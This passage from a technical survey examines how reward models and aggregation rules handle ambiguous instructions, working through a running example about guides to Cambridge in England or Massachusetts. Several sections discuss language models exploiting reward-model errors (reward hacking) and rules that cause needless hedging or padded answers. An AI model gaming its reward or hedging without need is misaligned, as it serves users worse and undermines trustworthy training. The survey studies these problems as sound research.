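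For language models, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the test described earlier, in which a standard reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Averaging their set of reward functions reduced this to 17.6%, and using the functions' 10th percentile reduced it to 15.0%. The categorical distributional model, with its own cautious rule, reduced it slightly further, to 13.4%. This fits their view that linked scores matter less when a system only judges single responses.

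### Matching the share of people

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a weighted set of reward functions, called an ensemble, on the proportion of annotators who chose each response. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of people who do. With weights α_j, its predicted share is

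Σ_j α_j × (1 if r_j(A) > r_j(B), otherwise 0).

The two Cambridge functions, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, are perfectly calibrated.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known shares, so it is probably infeasible for large cases. Approximate calibration needs few functions, because a number proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average squared error of ε. Their training method adds one reward model at a time. It trains each new model to predict the error that the earlier ones leave, then adjusts all the weights.

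They trained eight models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama 3 8B. Two to four models were often enough to get below the lowest error possible for a single deterministic reward function, and improvement slowed after about six. The comparison assumes that a single function predicts everyone will choose the response it scores higher, so its squared error is at least 0.16 on a pair that divides people 60–40. A Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% for such a pair, although in practice its predictions for divided pairs are often poor.

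Calibration doesn't show that the functions are readings. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures can produce the same shares. Both ensembles below predict that A beats B, A beats C and C beats B, each 60% of the time:

| Order, best to worst | Ensemble of the two readings | Another calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 60% | 20% |
| B, C, A | 40% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 40% |
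| B, A, C | 0% | 40% |

The second ensemble has no function for the American reading. One of its functions ranks the American guide first, the English guide second and the guide to both cities last, which makes no sense for someone visiting either city. The training method makes such functions more likely because a model trained on leftover errors corrects earlier models and need not represent a sensible point of view on its own.

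The weights are also the same for every instruction, while the popularity of readings varies. If 90% of people who write "Draw a bat" mean the animal, two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can't represent that, because they can only predict that 0%, 40%, 60% or 100% of people mean it. More functions would allow more values, but then each reading would be spread over several of them. Fixed weights are better suited to representing types of user that persist across instructions than to representing readings.

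### Ensembles that differ by chance

Some ensembles are meant to reduce the effect of individual reward models' errors, not to represent differences between people. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained reward models on the same data from different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. Combining several reward models made it harder for a language model to earn high scores by exploiting one reward model's errors. The benefit was larger when the seeds differed from the start of pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text, than when they differed only in the final training on preferences.

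Eisenstein and colleagues found that the language model could still exploit flaws shared by every reward model in an ensemble. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the language model trained on it converges to the behaviour that suits the ensemble's biased average reward.

Merged readings are one such shared bias. Standard reward models trained on enough choices between the Cambridge responses would all rank them A, C, B, regardless of seed, and their agreement would look like certainty. If they disagreed, the likely reason would be too little data. A developer who treated each model as a different reading would therefore find fewer readings as the amount of data grew.

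### Evidence that a function is a reading

Three changes would help a developer tell what a set of learned functions represents:

| What the functions represent | Retrain with a new seed | Give the same person other instructions | Clarify the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of one instruction | Similar functions return | A person's function may change | One function fits nearly everyone |
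| Lasting kinds of user | Similar functions return | A person's function stays the same | The division remains |
| Accidents of training | Different functions appear | No stable match with people | No consistent change |

Clarification is the most informative of the three. If the instruction becomes "Write a short guide to Cambridge, Massachusetts", people should now prefer B, whichever city they had meant before. If one function represents the American reading, it should predict nearly all of their choices.

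Most of the published evidence does not test whether reward models represent several readings of an ambiguous instruction. The hidden variables that Poddar and colleagues learned form clusters that match the simulated users, but those users were designed to be types with lasting preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that the functions in an ensemble rank responses differently, which could be true in any row of the table. Hwang and colleagues come closest, because they know the correct command and check whether GPT-5 recovers it. However, GPT-5 writes out the candidate readings before the reward model learns from them.

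If annotators stated their readings, developers could keep those readings out of training and then check whether one of the functions predicts the choices of each group that shares a reading. The test should include new responses, such as a guide to Harvard Square, because a function that only fits the original choices might rank A and B correctly without representing either city. None of these studies compared learned functions with readings stated by the people who made the choices.

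## Choosing one response when the readings disagree

A system sends one response to an instruction, and the algorithms that train language models need one score for each response. A developer who has scored the readings separately therefore needs an aggregation rule to combine those scores into one. Standard reward models follow the Borda count by default. In the Cambridge example, the rule determines whether people get a guide to one city or to both.

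### Five rules

Five rules recur in this work:

- The mean weights the score under each reading by the share of people who hold that reading.
- The Borda count is a response's average chance of being preferred to the others.
- The worst case is the response's lowest score under any reading.
- A low quantile is the score that some small share of people, such as 1%, would put the response at or below.
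- The deviation rule takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, here 0.4.

The table applies them to response A, the guide to the English city, and response C, the brief guide to both. In the columns marked 90–10, 90% of people, rather than 60%, mean the English city. Response B never wins at either split.

| Rule | A at 60–40 | C at 60–40 | A at 90–10 | C at 90–10 | A wins when the share meaning England exceeds |
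|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 70% |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | never, unless everyone means England |
| 1% quantile | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 99% |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.7 | about 85% |

At 60–40, every rule except the Borda count selects C. At 90–10, the mean and the deviation rule switch to A, but the worst-case rule still selects C. Nine people in ten then get a brief guide to two cities when they wanted a full guide to one, and the average value is 0.7 instead of the 0.9 that A would give. The worst-case rule would select C even at 999 to 1, because it ignores how many people hold each reading. This caution can produce needless hedging, since most instructions have some far-fetched reading. It can also produce ties. If the developer adds Cambridge, Ontario to the list,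 all three responses have a worst case of 0, and the rule can't choose between them.

Using the worst case has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of how common each reading is. A low quantile requires a rough estimate and ignores readings rarer than its threshold. For example, a 20% quantile would select C when the readings split 60–40 and A when they split 90–10.

Developers who use the mean can still be cautious if they record how much harm a wrong guess does. If the English guide were worth −3 instead of 0 to someone visiting Massachusetts, A's mean at 90–10 would be 0.6 and C would be chosen. This limits hedging to instructions where a misreading would be harmful.

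The deviation rule is flawed because it can lower a response's score when an improvement helps some people and hurts nobody. Suppose the split is 90–10 and someone improves C's American section, so that C is worth 1 to the 10% who mean Massachusetts and still 0.7 to everyone else. C's score falls from 0.70 to 0.694 because the improvement adds more to the penalty for spread than to the mean.

### Comparing scores across readings

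Most of these rules compare scores under one reading with scores under another. Ranking responses by their mean score depends only on how much their scores differ under each reading. With the readings weighted 60–40, replacing A with C lowers the score by 0.3 for people who mean England and raises it by 0.7 for people who mean Massachusetts. These amounts must be in the same unit for the mean to weigh one against the other.

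The worst-case rule compares score levels across readings instead. Adding 1 to every score under the American reading would not change anyone's preferences or the order by mean, but it would raise A's worst case from 0 to 1, and A would then rank above C. Low quantiles also depend on levels, and the deviation rule depends on both levels and units. The Borda count uses only ranks, so it doesn't require comparing levels or units across readings.

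Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether a good rule must compare one person's welfare with another's. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, concludes that the claim that it must is wrong if taken narrowly, but defensible in a broader, revised form. Comparing readings is easier than comparing people, because the same traveller might write the instruction before a trip to either city and could judge how bad the wrong guide would be in each case.

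*The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates the classic argument for the mean, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over uncertain prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the group's preferences satisfy these axioms and treat everyone alike, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

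The argument for using the mean reward across readings is more direct for an ambiguous instruction, because one person wrote it and the mean is the expected value to that person. Fairness becomes a concern when the same people repeatedly hold the minority reading, such as Massachusetts residents whose place names a system always takes to mean places in England.

*Balancing Act* (2024) describes a family of rules, the generalised mean, that ranges from the mean to the worst case and includes the product of the scores, known as Nash welfare. Halpern and colleagues, in their survey of social choice and alignment, compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The means are equal, but the product is higher for the first response. In the Cambridge example, A's product is 0 however few people mean Massachusetts, so using the product leads to hedging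 as readily as using the worst case. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the product as its main rule and finds that switching to the mean or the worst case does not change how fast the method learns from data, so the choice between them is mainly about whom to serve.

Halpern and colleagues also report how much average value the Borda count can lose. The result assumes values between 0 and 1 and annotators who make Bradley-Terry errors, with a parameter η that is higher for more reliable annotators. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable average to the Borda winner's average grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². The guarantee is weaker for more reliable annotators because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. With one comparison per annotator, no rule can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback,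 which trains on win rates directly instead of turning them into scores, achieves this limit. But with error-free choices it would also select A in the Cambridge example, because A beats each of the other responses 60% of the time.

### Caution about errors and caution about people

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several cautious rules from one formula:

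cautious score = −β log(average of exp(−score / β)).

This value is the lowest total an adversary could reach by changing the probabilities of a response's scores, where the total is the new average score plus β times the KL divergence from the original probabilities. When β is very large, the KL term outweighs any reduction in the average score, so the value is close to the original mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put nearly all the probability on the lowest score, so the value is close to that score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the value is the mean minus variance/(2β).

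A's scores are far from normally distributed. With a 60–40 split and β at 0.1, the full formula gives A a score of 0.09. The variance version gives −0.6, even though A is worth at least 0 to everyone. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the variance version can be too pessimistic, but they still recommend it for small ensembles, which provide too few scores to show the shape of the distribution. With five reward models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

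Their purpose is to stop a language model from exploiting a reward model's mistakes, which is a different reason for caution than a real disagreement between readings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) treats the two alike. Its method lowers the reward wherever its own value estimates differ or annotators disagree, assuming that either is a sign of a wrong reward. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated environments with synthetic annotators. The assumption fails in the Cambridge example because each annotator is right about the city they have in mind.

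Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, tested cautious selection with human raters. Some raters supplied the scores used to choose a response, and others judged the chosen one. The most successful version selected the response with the least spread among those whose cautious scores were close to the best. Its average human rating was 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing the response with the highest mean score. On the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, the two methods tied 80 times in 100 and the cautious method's average gain was 0.13. On the fifth with the most disagreement, the cautious method won 51 times, tied 45 and lost 4, with an average gain of 1.04.

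If the estimated averages had been right, no cautious rule could have raised the average rating, because choosing the response with the highest average already maximizes it. The gain must come largely from avoiding responses whose averages were overestimated, which widely spread scores helped to identify. The experiment is therefore better evidence for caution about estimation errors than for caution about disagreement among readers.

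When several raters are not available, Zou and colleagues reword each response without changing its style and measure how much a reward model's score changes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after they accounted for average score and length. It would probably miss the disagreement about Cambridge, because rewording a guide to the English city doesn't change which Cambridge it describes.

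### The worst case in training

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) optimize for the worst case while training the language model. They start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They then retrain each reward model on its own annotators' choices, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, they find the group with the lowest average score and update the language model to raise that score.

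In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from three pairs of groups with different tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, chose the trained model's answers over those of its starting model, Tulu2-7B.

| Reward used in training | Pair 1, group A | Pair 1, group B | Pair 2, group A | Pair 2, group B | Pair 3, group A | Pair 3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
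| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten times as many in group A | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

When group A was ten times larger, training with one reward model made the answers worse for group B than before training. But MaxMin-RLHF was apparently trained on groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF scored 2 to 8 points higher than that row for group B and 1 to 2 points higher for group A. Each figure comes from only 50 instructions, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the best evidence for the gains is that they appear in all three pairs.

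Group A lost nothing, whereas people who mean England in the Cambridge example lose 0.3 each when the response is chosen for the worst case. This is probably because the groups' tastes were compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A review can easily be both, but a guide can't be wholly about each of two cities.

The method also protects groups of people rather than readings. It assigns each annotator to the same group for every instruction and compares the groups' averages over all prompts. A group could therefore get the wrong city and still not count as worst off if it did well on other prompts. Comparing the averages requires the reward models to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide. *MPO* (2025) points to unstable training and the computing needed for several reward models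 as practical problems.

### Low quantiles and harmful responses

In the test described earlier, Siththaranjan and colleagues also applied a low quantile to reward models trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The table gives results for the mean and the 1% quantile, including how often each model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on harmless prompts.

| Reward model | Harmful response preferred, mean | Harmful response preferred, 1% quantile | Helpfulness accuracy, mean | Helpfulness accuracy, 1% quantile |
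|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | – | 68.2% | – |
| Mean-and-variance | 30.5% | 20.3% | 68.4% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did when responses were compared by mean score, so predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The quantile rule reduced how often the categorical model preferred harmful responses to about half the standard model's rate. The categorical model's helpfulness accuracy was 2 points lower than the standard model's with or without the rule.

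A low quantile suits this problem because a badly harmful response should lose however helpful it is. A wrong guess about Cambridge is usually a less serious failure. The helpfulness test is also weak evidence of whether the rule leads to hedging, because it does not assess ambiguous instructions separately.

*RVPO* (2026) applies similar reasoning to training with many criteria. If a method averages the criteria, a response can make up for failing one by doing well on others. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, penalising variance between up to 17 criteria gave better results than averaging them.

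### Ranking, abstaining and training with the diffusion model

Wang, He and colleagues sampled 32 scores per response from their diffusion reward model and ranked responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. This is far milder than ranking by the 1% quantile. In a normal distribution, 34% of scores lie below their cutoff, while the 1% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Their rule did better than the mean alone in every best-of-N test, but by less than 0.4 points. The largest gain, from about 68.2 to 68.6, was on helpfulness in the RMB benchmark with three candidates.

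Abstaining helped much more. For each set of candidates, they estimated the chance that the runner-up's score exceeds the winner's, and set aside the 30% of cases where the choice was least certain. Compared with the same model answering everything, accuracy on the remaining cases was 4.6 to 7.3 points higher on RMB, and 2.8 points higher on average on the part of the PPE benchmark that has checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A standard reward model can also abstain when its top two scores are close, and the results do not show whether the diffusion model does this better.

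The Cambridge example would be an early candidate for abstention. The mean ranks C first and A second, but A is better for 60% of people. The method is less reliable for comparing A with B, because it samples their scores separately. Although 40% of people prefer B, it would put the chance that B scores higher at 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Abstaining also doesn't settle what the system should do instead, such as asking the user.

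Wang, He and colleagues also used their model as the reward for training an 8B language model. The trained model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 when they used the encoder's original reward model and 59.4 before training. On Arena-Hard v2 it scored 2.0, compared with 1.3 with the original reward model and 1.0 before training. The gains are modest, and because the model's default score is the mean, they are stronger evidence of better average scores than of any benefit from the spread.

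Different rules for combining scores often give similar results. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared six ways of combining five judges' scores, including the mean, the minimum and a penalty for uncertainty. With 32 candidates for each of 120 prompts, no rule selected measurably better responses than the mean did. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) found a similar result in an earlier experiment with people, using the mean, the minimum and the product of predicted ratings to choose statements for groups with different opinions. Contrary to expectations, statements chosen by the mean did better for the least satisfied member than those chosen by the minimum. The rules can differ only when some candidate is much better under one reading than another, and errors in the predicted scores can easily be larger than the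 difference.

### Matching the distribution of labels

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, avoid choosing a single answer. They train a language model to write out a probability for each possible label, and reward it for matching the proportions in which annotators chose the labels:

reward = disagreement among annotators × (1 − distance between the two distributions).

The disagreement is the entropy of the annotators' labels, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the distributions match.

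One test used ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training on majority labels made the model worse at predicting how people divide, raising the average distance between its predictions and their judgments from 0.375 to 0.477. Training with the new reward lowered the distance to 0.181. It also predicted the most common label more accurately, at 76.8% compared with 69.9% for majority training. On emotions in recorded speech, the distance fell only from 0.580 to 0.544.

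Most of the improvement came from matching the distribution. The distance on ChaosNLI was already 0.192 without the weight for disagreement. Under the formulas as written, the weight should have very little effect. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same item and divides their rewards by the standard deviation. Every answer to an item has the same weight, so the division cancels the weight, except when annotators are unanimous and all the rewards are zero.

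A person who asks for a guide needs one response, but a distribution over labels only describes how people divide. A system could match the 60–40 split by sending guide A to 60% of people at random and guide B to the rest. Without information about which city each person meant, only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, would get the right guide. Sending everyone guide A would be right for 60%, and guide C would be worth 0.7 to everyone. Training of this kind would be more useful one step earlier, to predict how common each reading is, because the mean, the low quantile and the deviation rule all depend on those proportions.

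## Rewarding answers that cover several readings and questions that settle them

An aggregation rule can only choose among the responses it has. In the Cambridge example, the best of the three responses scores only 0.7 on average. A system can improve on that by answering each reading properly or by asking the user which one they meant, and developers can design a reward for either behaviour.

### Rewarding a list of readings

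Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a language model to reason about what a request could mean, then write a multi-answer response, which lists up to five readings with an answer to each. One request to a film database is for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs a different database query.

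The training data contain only accepted answers, one for a clear question and several for an ambiguous one, so nobody has to write down the readings. The program first measures how similar each of the model's answers is to each accepted answer. For database queries, the similarity is 1 if both queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. For questions about a text, it is a score from 0 to 1 based on the words the two answers share. The program then pairs each accepted answer with at most one of the model's answers, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity.

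Suppose someone asks, "Which river is Cambridge on?" The accepted answers are "River Cam" and "Charles River", and the model gives three answers:

| Model's answer | Similarity to "River Cam" | Similarity to "Charles River" |
|---|---|---|
| River Cam | 1 | 0.5 |
| River Thames | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Charles River | 0.5 | 1 |

The best pairing matches the two correct answers with themselves, for a total of 2, and leaves "River Thames" out. The reward for an ambiguous question is

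recall = total similarity of the pairs / number of accepted answers,

which is 2/2, or 1. The reward for a clear question is

precision = total similarity of the pairs / number of answers the model gave.

If the question had specified Cambridge in England, only "River Cam" would be acceptable, so the same three answers would earn 1/3 and "River Cam" alone would earn 1.

Recall alone would reward padding, because an extra answer can never lower it. In the example, a model that answers only "River Cam" scores 0.5. Adding "River Thames" raises the score to 0.75, because this wrong answer shares the word "river" with the missing answer. Training on recall alone would therefore favour giving five answers to every question, even a clear one.

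Precision on clear questions counteracts this only if the model can tell which questions are clear. Suppose it can't, and each ambiguous question has two accepted answers. Giving two answers earns 1 on ambiguous questions and 0.5 on clear ones, while giving one answer earns 0.5 on ambiguous questions and 1 on clear ones. Always giving two answers therefore earns more on average if more than half of the training questions are ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeat the ambiguous examples until they outnumber the clear ones three to one. Without this repetition, 30% of the database questions and 11% of the questions about passages would be ambiguous.

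The table shows results on Ambrosia, a set of database questions, and Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about passages. Full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model gave every accepted answer. Precision covers only the clear questions. All rows except the last use Qwen3 4B.

| Model | Ambrosia, full coverage | Ambrosia, precision | Abg-CoQA, full coverage | Abg-CoQA, precision |
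|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to list readings | 3.8% | 18.8% | 45.5% | 40.6% |
| Trained to copy example answers | 58.8% | 74.7% | 20.3% | 70.6% |
| Trained with recall and precision rewards | 74.1% | 74.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| The same rewards without rebalancing | 9.2% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted, high reasoning effort | 16.0% | 53.8% | – | – |

The rewards greatly improved coverage. Without rebalancing, the model went back to giving single answers, which fits the calculation above. The trained model also covered 49.1% of ambiguous questions on AmbiQT, a database benchmark it had not trained on, compared with 9.1% for the model trained to copy examples. But on Abg-CoQA, about three in five of its answers to clear questions matched nothing acceptable. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are safer than silently committing to a wrong one. That argument is good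 for medical questions but weaker when a reader asks something simple and has to search a list for the answer.

The reward checks the answers but not the stated readings. In a sample of 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset, people judged about nine in ten readings compatible with the answers paired with them. But recall does not discourage repetition, and the model's response to the film request listed five readings, four of which meant the same thing.

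Recall also ignores how common each reading is. For the Cambridge guides, it would give A and B a score of 0.5 each and C a score of 1, whether the split was 60–40 or 999 to 1. Nobody has a list of accepted guides to compare with, so a developer would need another way to measure success under each reading. A context-conditioned reward model could do this, and averaging its scores over the readings would be the same as using the mean rule with equal weights.

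Choosing among more samples cannot replace this training, because a reward model cannot select a reading that is missing from all the candidates. When Saparina and Lapata drew ten separate answers from the untrained model, the answers never covered every reading of an ambiguous database question.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

A system could instead ask which city the user means, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) says this is still rare in practice. Su and Cardie found that models often recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, a pattern they call "knowing but not showing".

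The results for clear questions make the evidence that models "know" when a question is ambiguous look weaker. The table shows how often each model called a question ambiguous and how often it asked for clarification when it had to answer.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
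| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

GPT-4o recognised four-fifths of the ambiguous questions partly because it called most questions ambiguous. When each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions is averaged with its accuracy on clear ones, the ten models score between 51% and 62%, and guessing would score 50%. Some questions labelled clear may be ambiguous, which would make the models look worse than they are. But a model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would ask many needless questions.

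The experiment may also overstate how often models ignore ambiguity. The prompt told them to answer the question, which discourages asking for clarification. A response that named two readings and answered both would also have counted as an answer, so the low rate of clarifying questions does not mean that every response assumed a single reading.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask clarifying questions. On ambiguous questions, the share of responses that asked for clarification fell from 4.9% to 2.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. A passage about Cambridge in England could therefore make a model less likely to ask which Cambridge the user meant, even though it doesn't make the English city a more likely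 reading.

### How labels for a single reply penalise questions

Su and Cardie suspect that the reward signal discourages clarifying questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that annotators prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question that contains no answer, because annotators compare two possible next replies without answering the question or seeing what the model would have written afterwards.

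Suppose annotators compare the three Cambridge guides with a fourth response, Q: "Do you mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts?" Annotators who think of England would probably rank the responses A, C, Q, B, and those who think of Massachusetts would probably rank them B, C, Q, A. If 60% think of England and 40% of Massachusetts, the Borda counts are 0.67 for C, 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.33 for Q. A standard reward model trained on these choices would score the question below every guide, although every user who answered it would get the right guide. Annotators who didn't notice the second city would presumably rank Q last, which would lower its score further.

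Neither paper tested this explanation directly. That would require training two otherwise identical models to choose between questions and answers, one on labels for single replies and the other on labels for completed conversations.

### Labels from the end of the conversation

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose judging a question by the answer it eventually leads to. Their method starts with a question that has several accepted answers and simulates one user for each. If the model asks a clarifying question, each simulated user replies in line with the answer they want, and the model then answers. The question's score is

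(1/k) × number of simulated users who get the answer they wanted,

where k is the number of users. A direct answer gets the same kind of score, and ties go to the direct answer.

For "Which river is Cambridge on?", the method would simulate two users who mean different cities. Answering "River Cam" at once satisfies one of them, for a score of 0.5. Asking which city they mean can satisfy both, for a score of 1. If the question had named the English city, asking and answering would both score 1, and the method would prefer the direct answer. The method also favours useful questions over vague ones, since "Could you tell me more?" may not lead the two users to different answers. But each accepted answer counts once, so a reading that one person in a hundred holds has as much influence as the most common one.

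The researchers turned these scores into preferences and trained three language models on them with DPO. The test set contained 1,172 ambiguous questions, with 3.7 answers each on average, and 788 clear ones. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the answers that simulated users received.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
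| Always asks, copying example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, preferences from a standard reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, preferences from completed conversations | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, preferences from completed conversations | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels from completed conversations raised F1 by about 5 points compared with labels from a standard reward model, Starling-RM-7B. This is good evidence that a standard reward model is poor at distinguishing useful clarifying questions from useless ones. But both methods only ranked questions against each other, so the result is little evidence of whether such a model scores answers higher than questions.

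The model that could choose between asking and answering was only slightly better than chance at deciding when to ask. With Llama 2, it answered 44% of questions directly and reached an F1 of 24.3. Choosing the same share of questions to answer directly at random gave an F1 of 23.4.

Results on the clear questions suggest a problem with the simulated users. Llama 2's F1 on these questions was 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it always asked first, although each question had only one accepted answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking can help a model recover the right answer even when the question is clear. But GPT-4 played the users and had access to the answer each one wanted. The researchers discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but the remaining replies could still contain clues to it. A real user who asked which river Cambridge is on would not know the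 answer and so could not give such a clue.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking also takes the user's time. Decision theorists call the improvement that a piece of information makes possible its value of information:

value of asking = average over replies of (best expected value after the reply) − best expected value now.

In the Cambridge example, any reply that names the city leads to a guide worth 1. If asking reduces that value by c, the system should ask when 1 − c exceeds the value of the best immediate response. With a 60–40 split, that response is C, worth 0.7, so the system should ask if c is below 0.3. With a 90–10 split, it is A, worth 0.9, so the system should ask only if c is below 0.1. The threshold stays at 0.3 whenever between 30% and 70% of people mean England, because C is still the best immediate response.

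This assumes everyone answers the question. If 20% of users left instead and got nothing, asking would be worth 0.8 − c. The system should then ask at 60–40 only if c is below 0.1, and never at 90–10.

To use this rule to decide whether to ask, a system needs scores for all the responses under the same reading. A standard reward model's merged scores don't provide this, and neither does a separate distribution of scores for each response. Those distributions were identical in the three populations compared earlier, yet the value of asking differs. A question that revealed which responses a person likes would be worth 0.30 when each person means one city, 0.23 when opinions of A and B are unrelated, and 0.18 when everyone who likes B also likes A.

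Many systems instead choose the question with the highest information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user. This can favour irrelevant questions. Suppose half of the people who ask for the guide are travelling alone, and the best guide doesn't depend on this. Asking whether they are travelling alone would yield 1 bit of information, compared with 0.97 bits for asking which city they mean, but the question about travelling alone would have zero value.

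Some training methods reward other features of a question. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, bases part of the reward for a clarifying question on its wording. A question such as "which type?" can earn this part, while "tell me more" can't. This discourages vague requests, but a well-worded question may still be unnecessary. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward for the final answer, a measure of how informative each question was, and a bonus that the model can earn only by clarifying ambiguous requests.

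### Estimating the value of a question

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) applies the value-of-information rule without any training. For ambiguous factual questions, a language model proposes five possible intents, scores how well each fits the conversation so far, and writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates a reply under every intent, updates the intent scores and writes the answer it would then give. The same language model acts as the reward model, scoring answers under each intent. The system asks the best question only if its value, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of answering at once.

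The method also allows for users who correct a wrong answer without being asked. If the penalty for making a user correct a guide is d, sending A immediately at 60–40 is worth 1 − 0.4d, because only the 40% who mean Massachusetts need to correct it. Asking first is worth 1 − c, where c is the penalty for making the user answer a question. Asking is therefore better only if d is more than 2.5 times c, or more than ten times c at 90–10. A wrong guide is easy to correct, but d would be much higher for an assistant that books a non-refundable hotel in the wrong city.

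On CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the value-of-information method mainly reduced the number of clarifying questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, answering immediately earned a correctness score of 0.495 out of 1. The value-of-information method reached 0.537 with 1.9 clarifying questions per conversation and 0.553 with 5.6. A version that used information gain instead peaked at 0.540 with 5.3. When users could correct answers, only the value-of-information method reduced the total number of clarifying questions and corrections.

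The researchers also tested household tasks in which a user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the method satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. Without the examples, the method satisfied 49.5%, about the same as always asking, but asked one-eleventh as many questions.

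More reasoning did not make GPT-5.4-mini ask more questions. When prompted to reason and then either ask or answer, it asked very few questions at settings above low effort, and its answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether to ask. So the tendency not to ask isn't limited to the older models that Su and Cardie tested.

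All of these results depend on simulated users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. That is reasonable support for using the simulated user to judge answers, but it doesn't show how real people would respond to being asked five questions.

### Learning when to stop asking

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, published in November, penalize each question during training. In their shopping dialogues, a user refers to an item with a phrase such as "that jacket", and the assistant either names an item or asks about one attribute, such as its price. It can ask at most three questions. A correct choice adds 1 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

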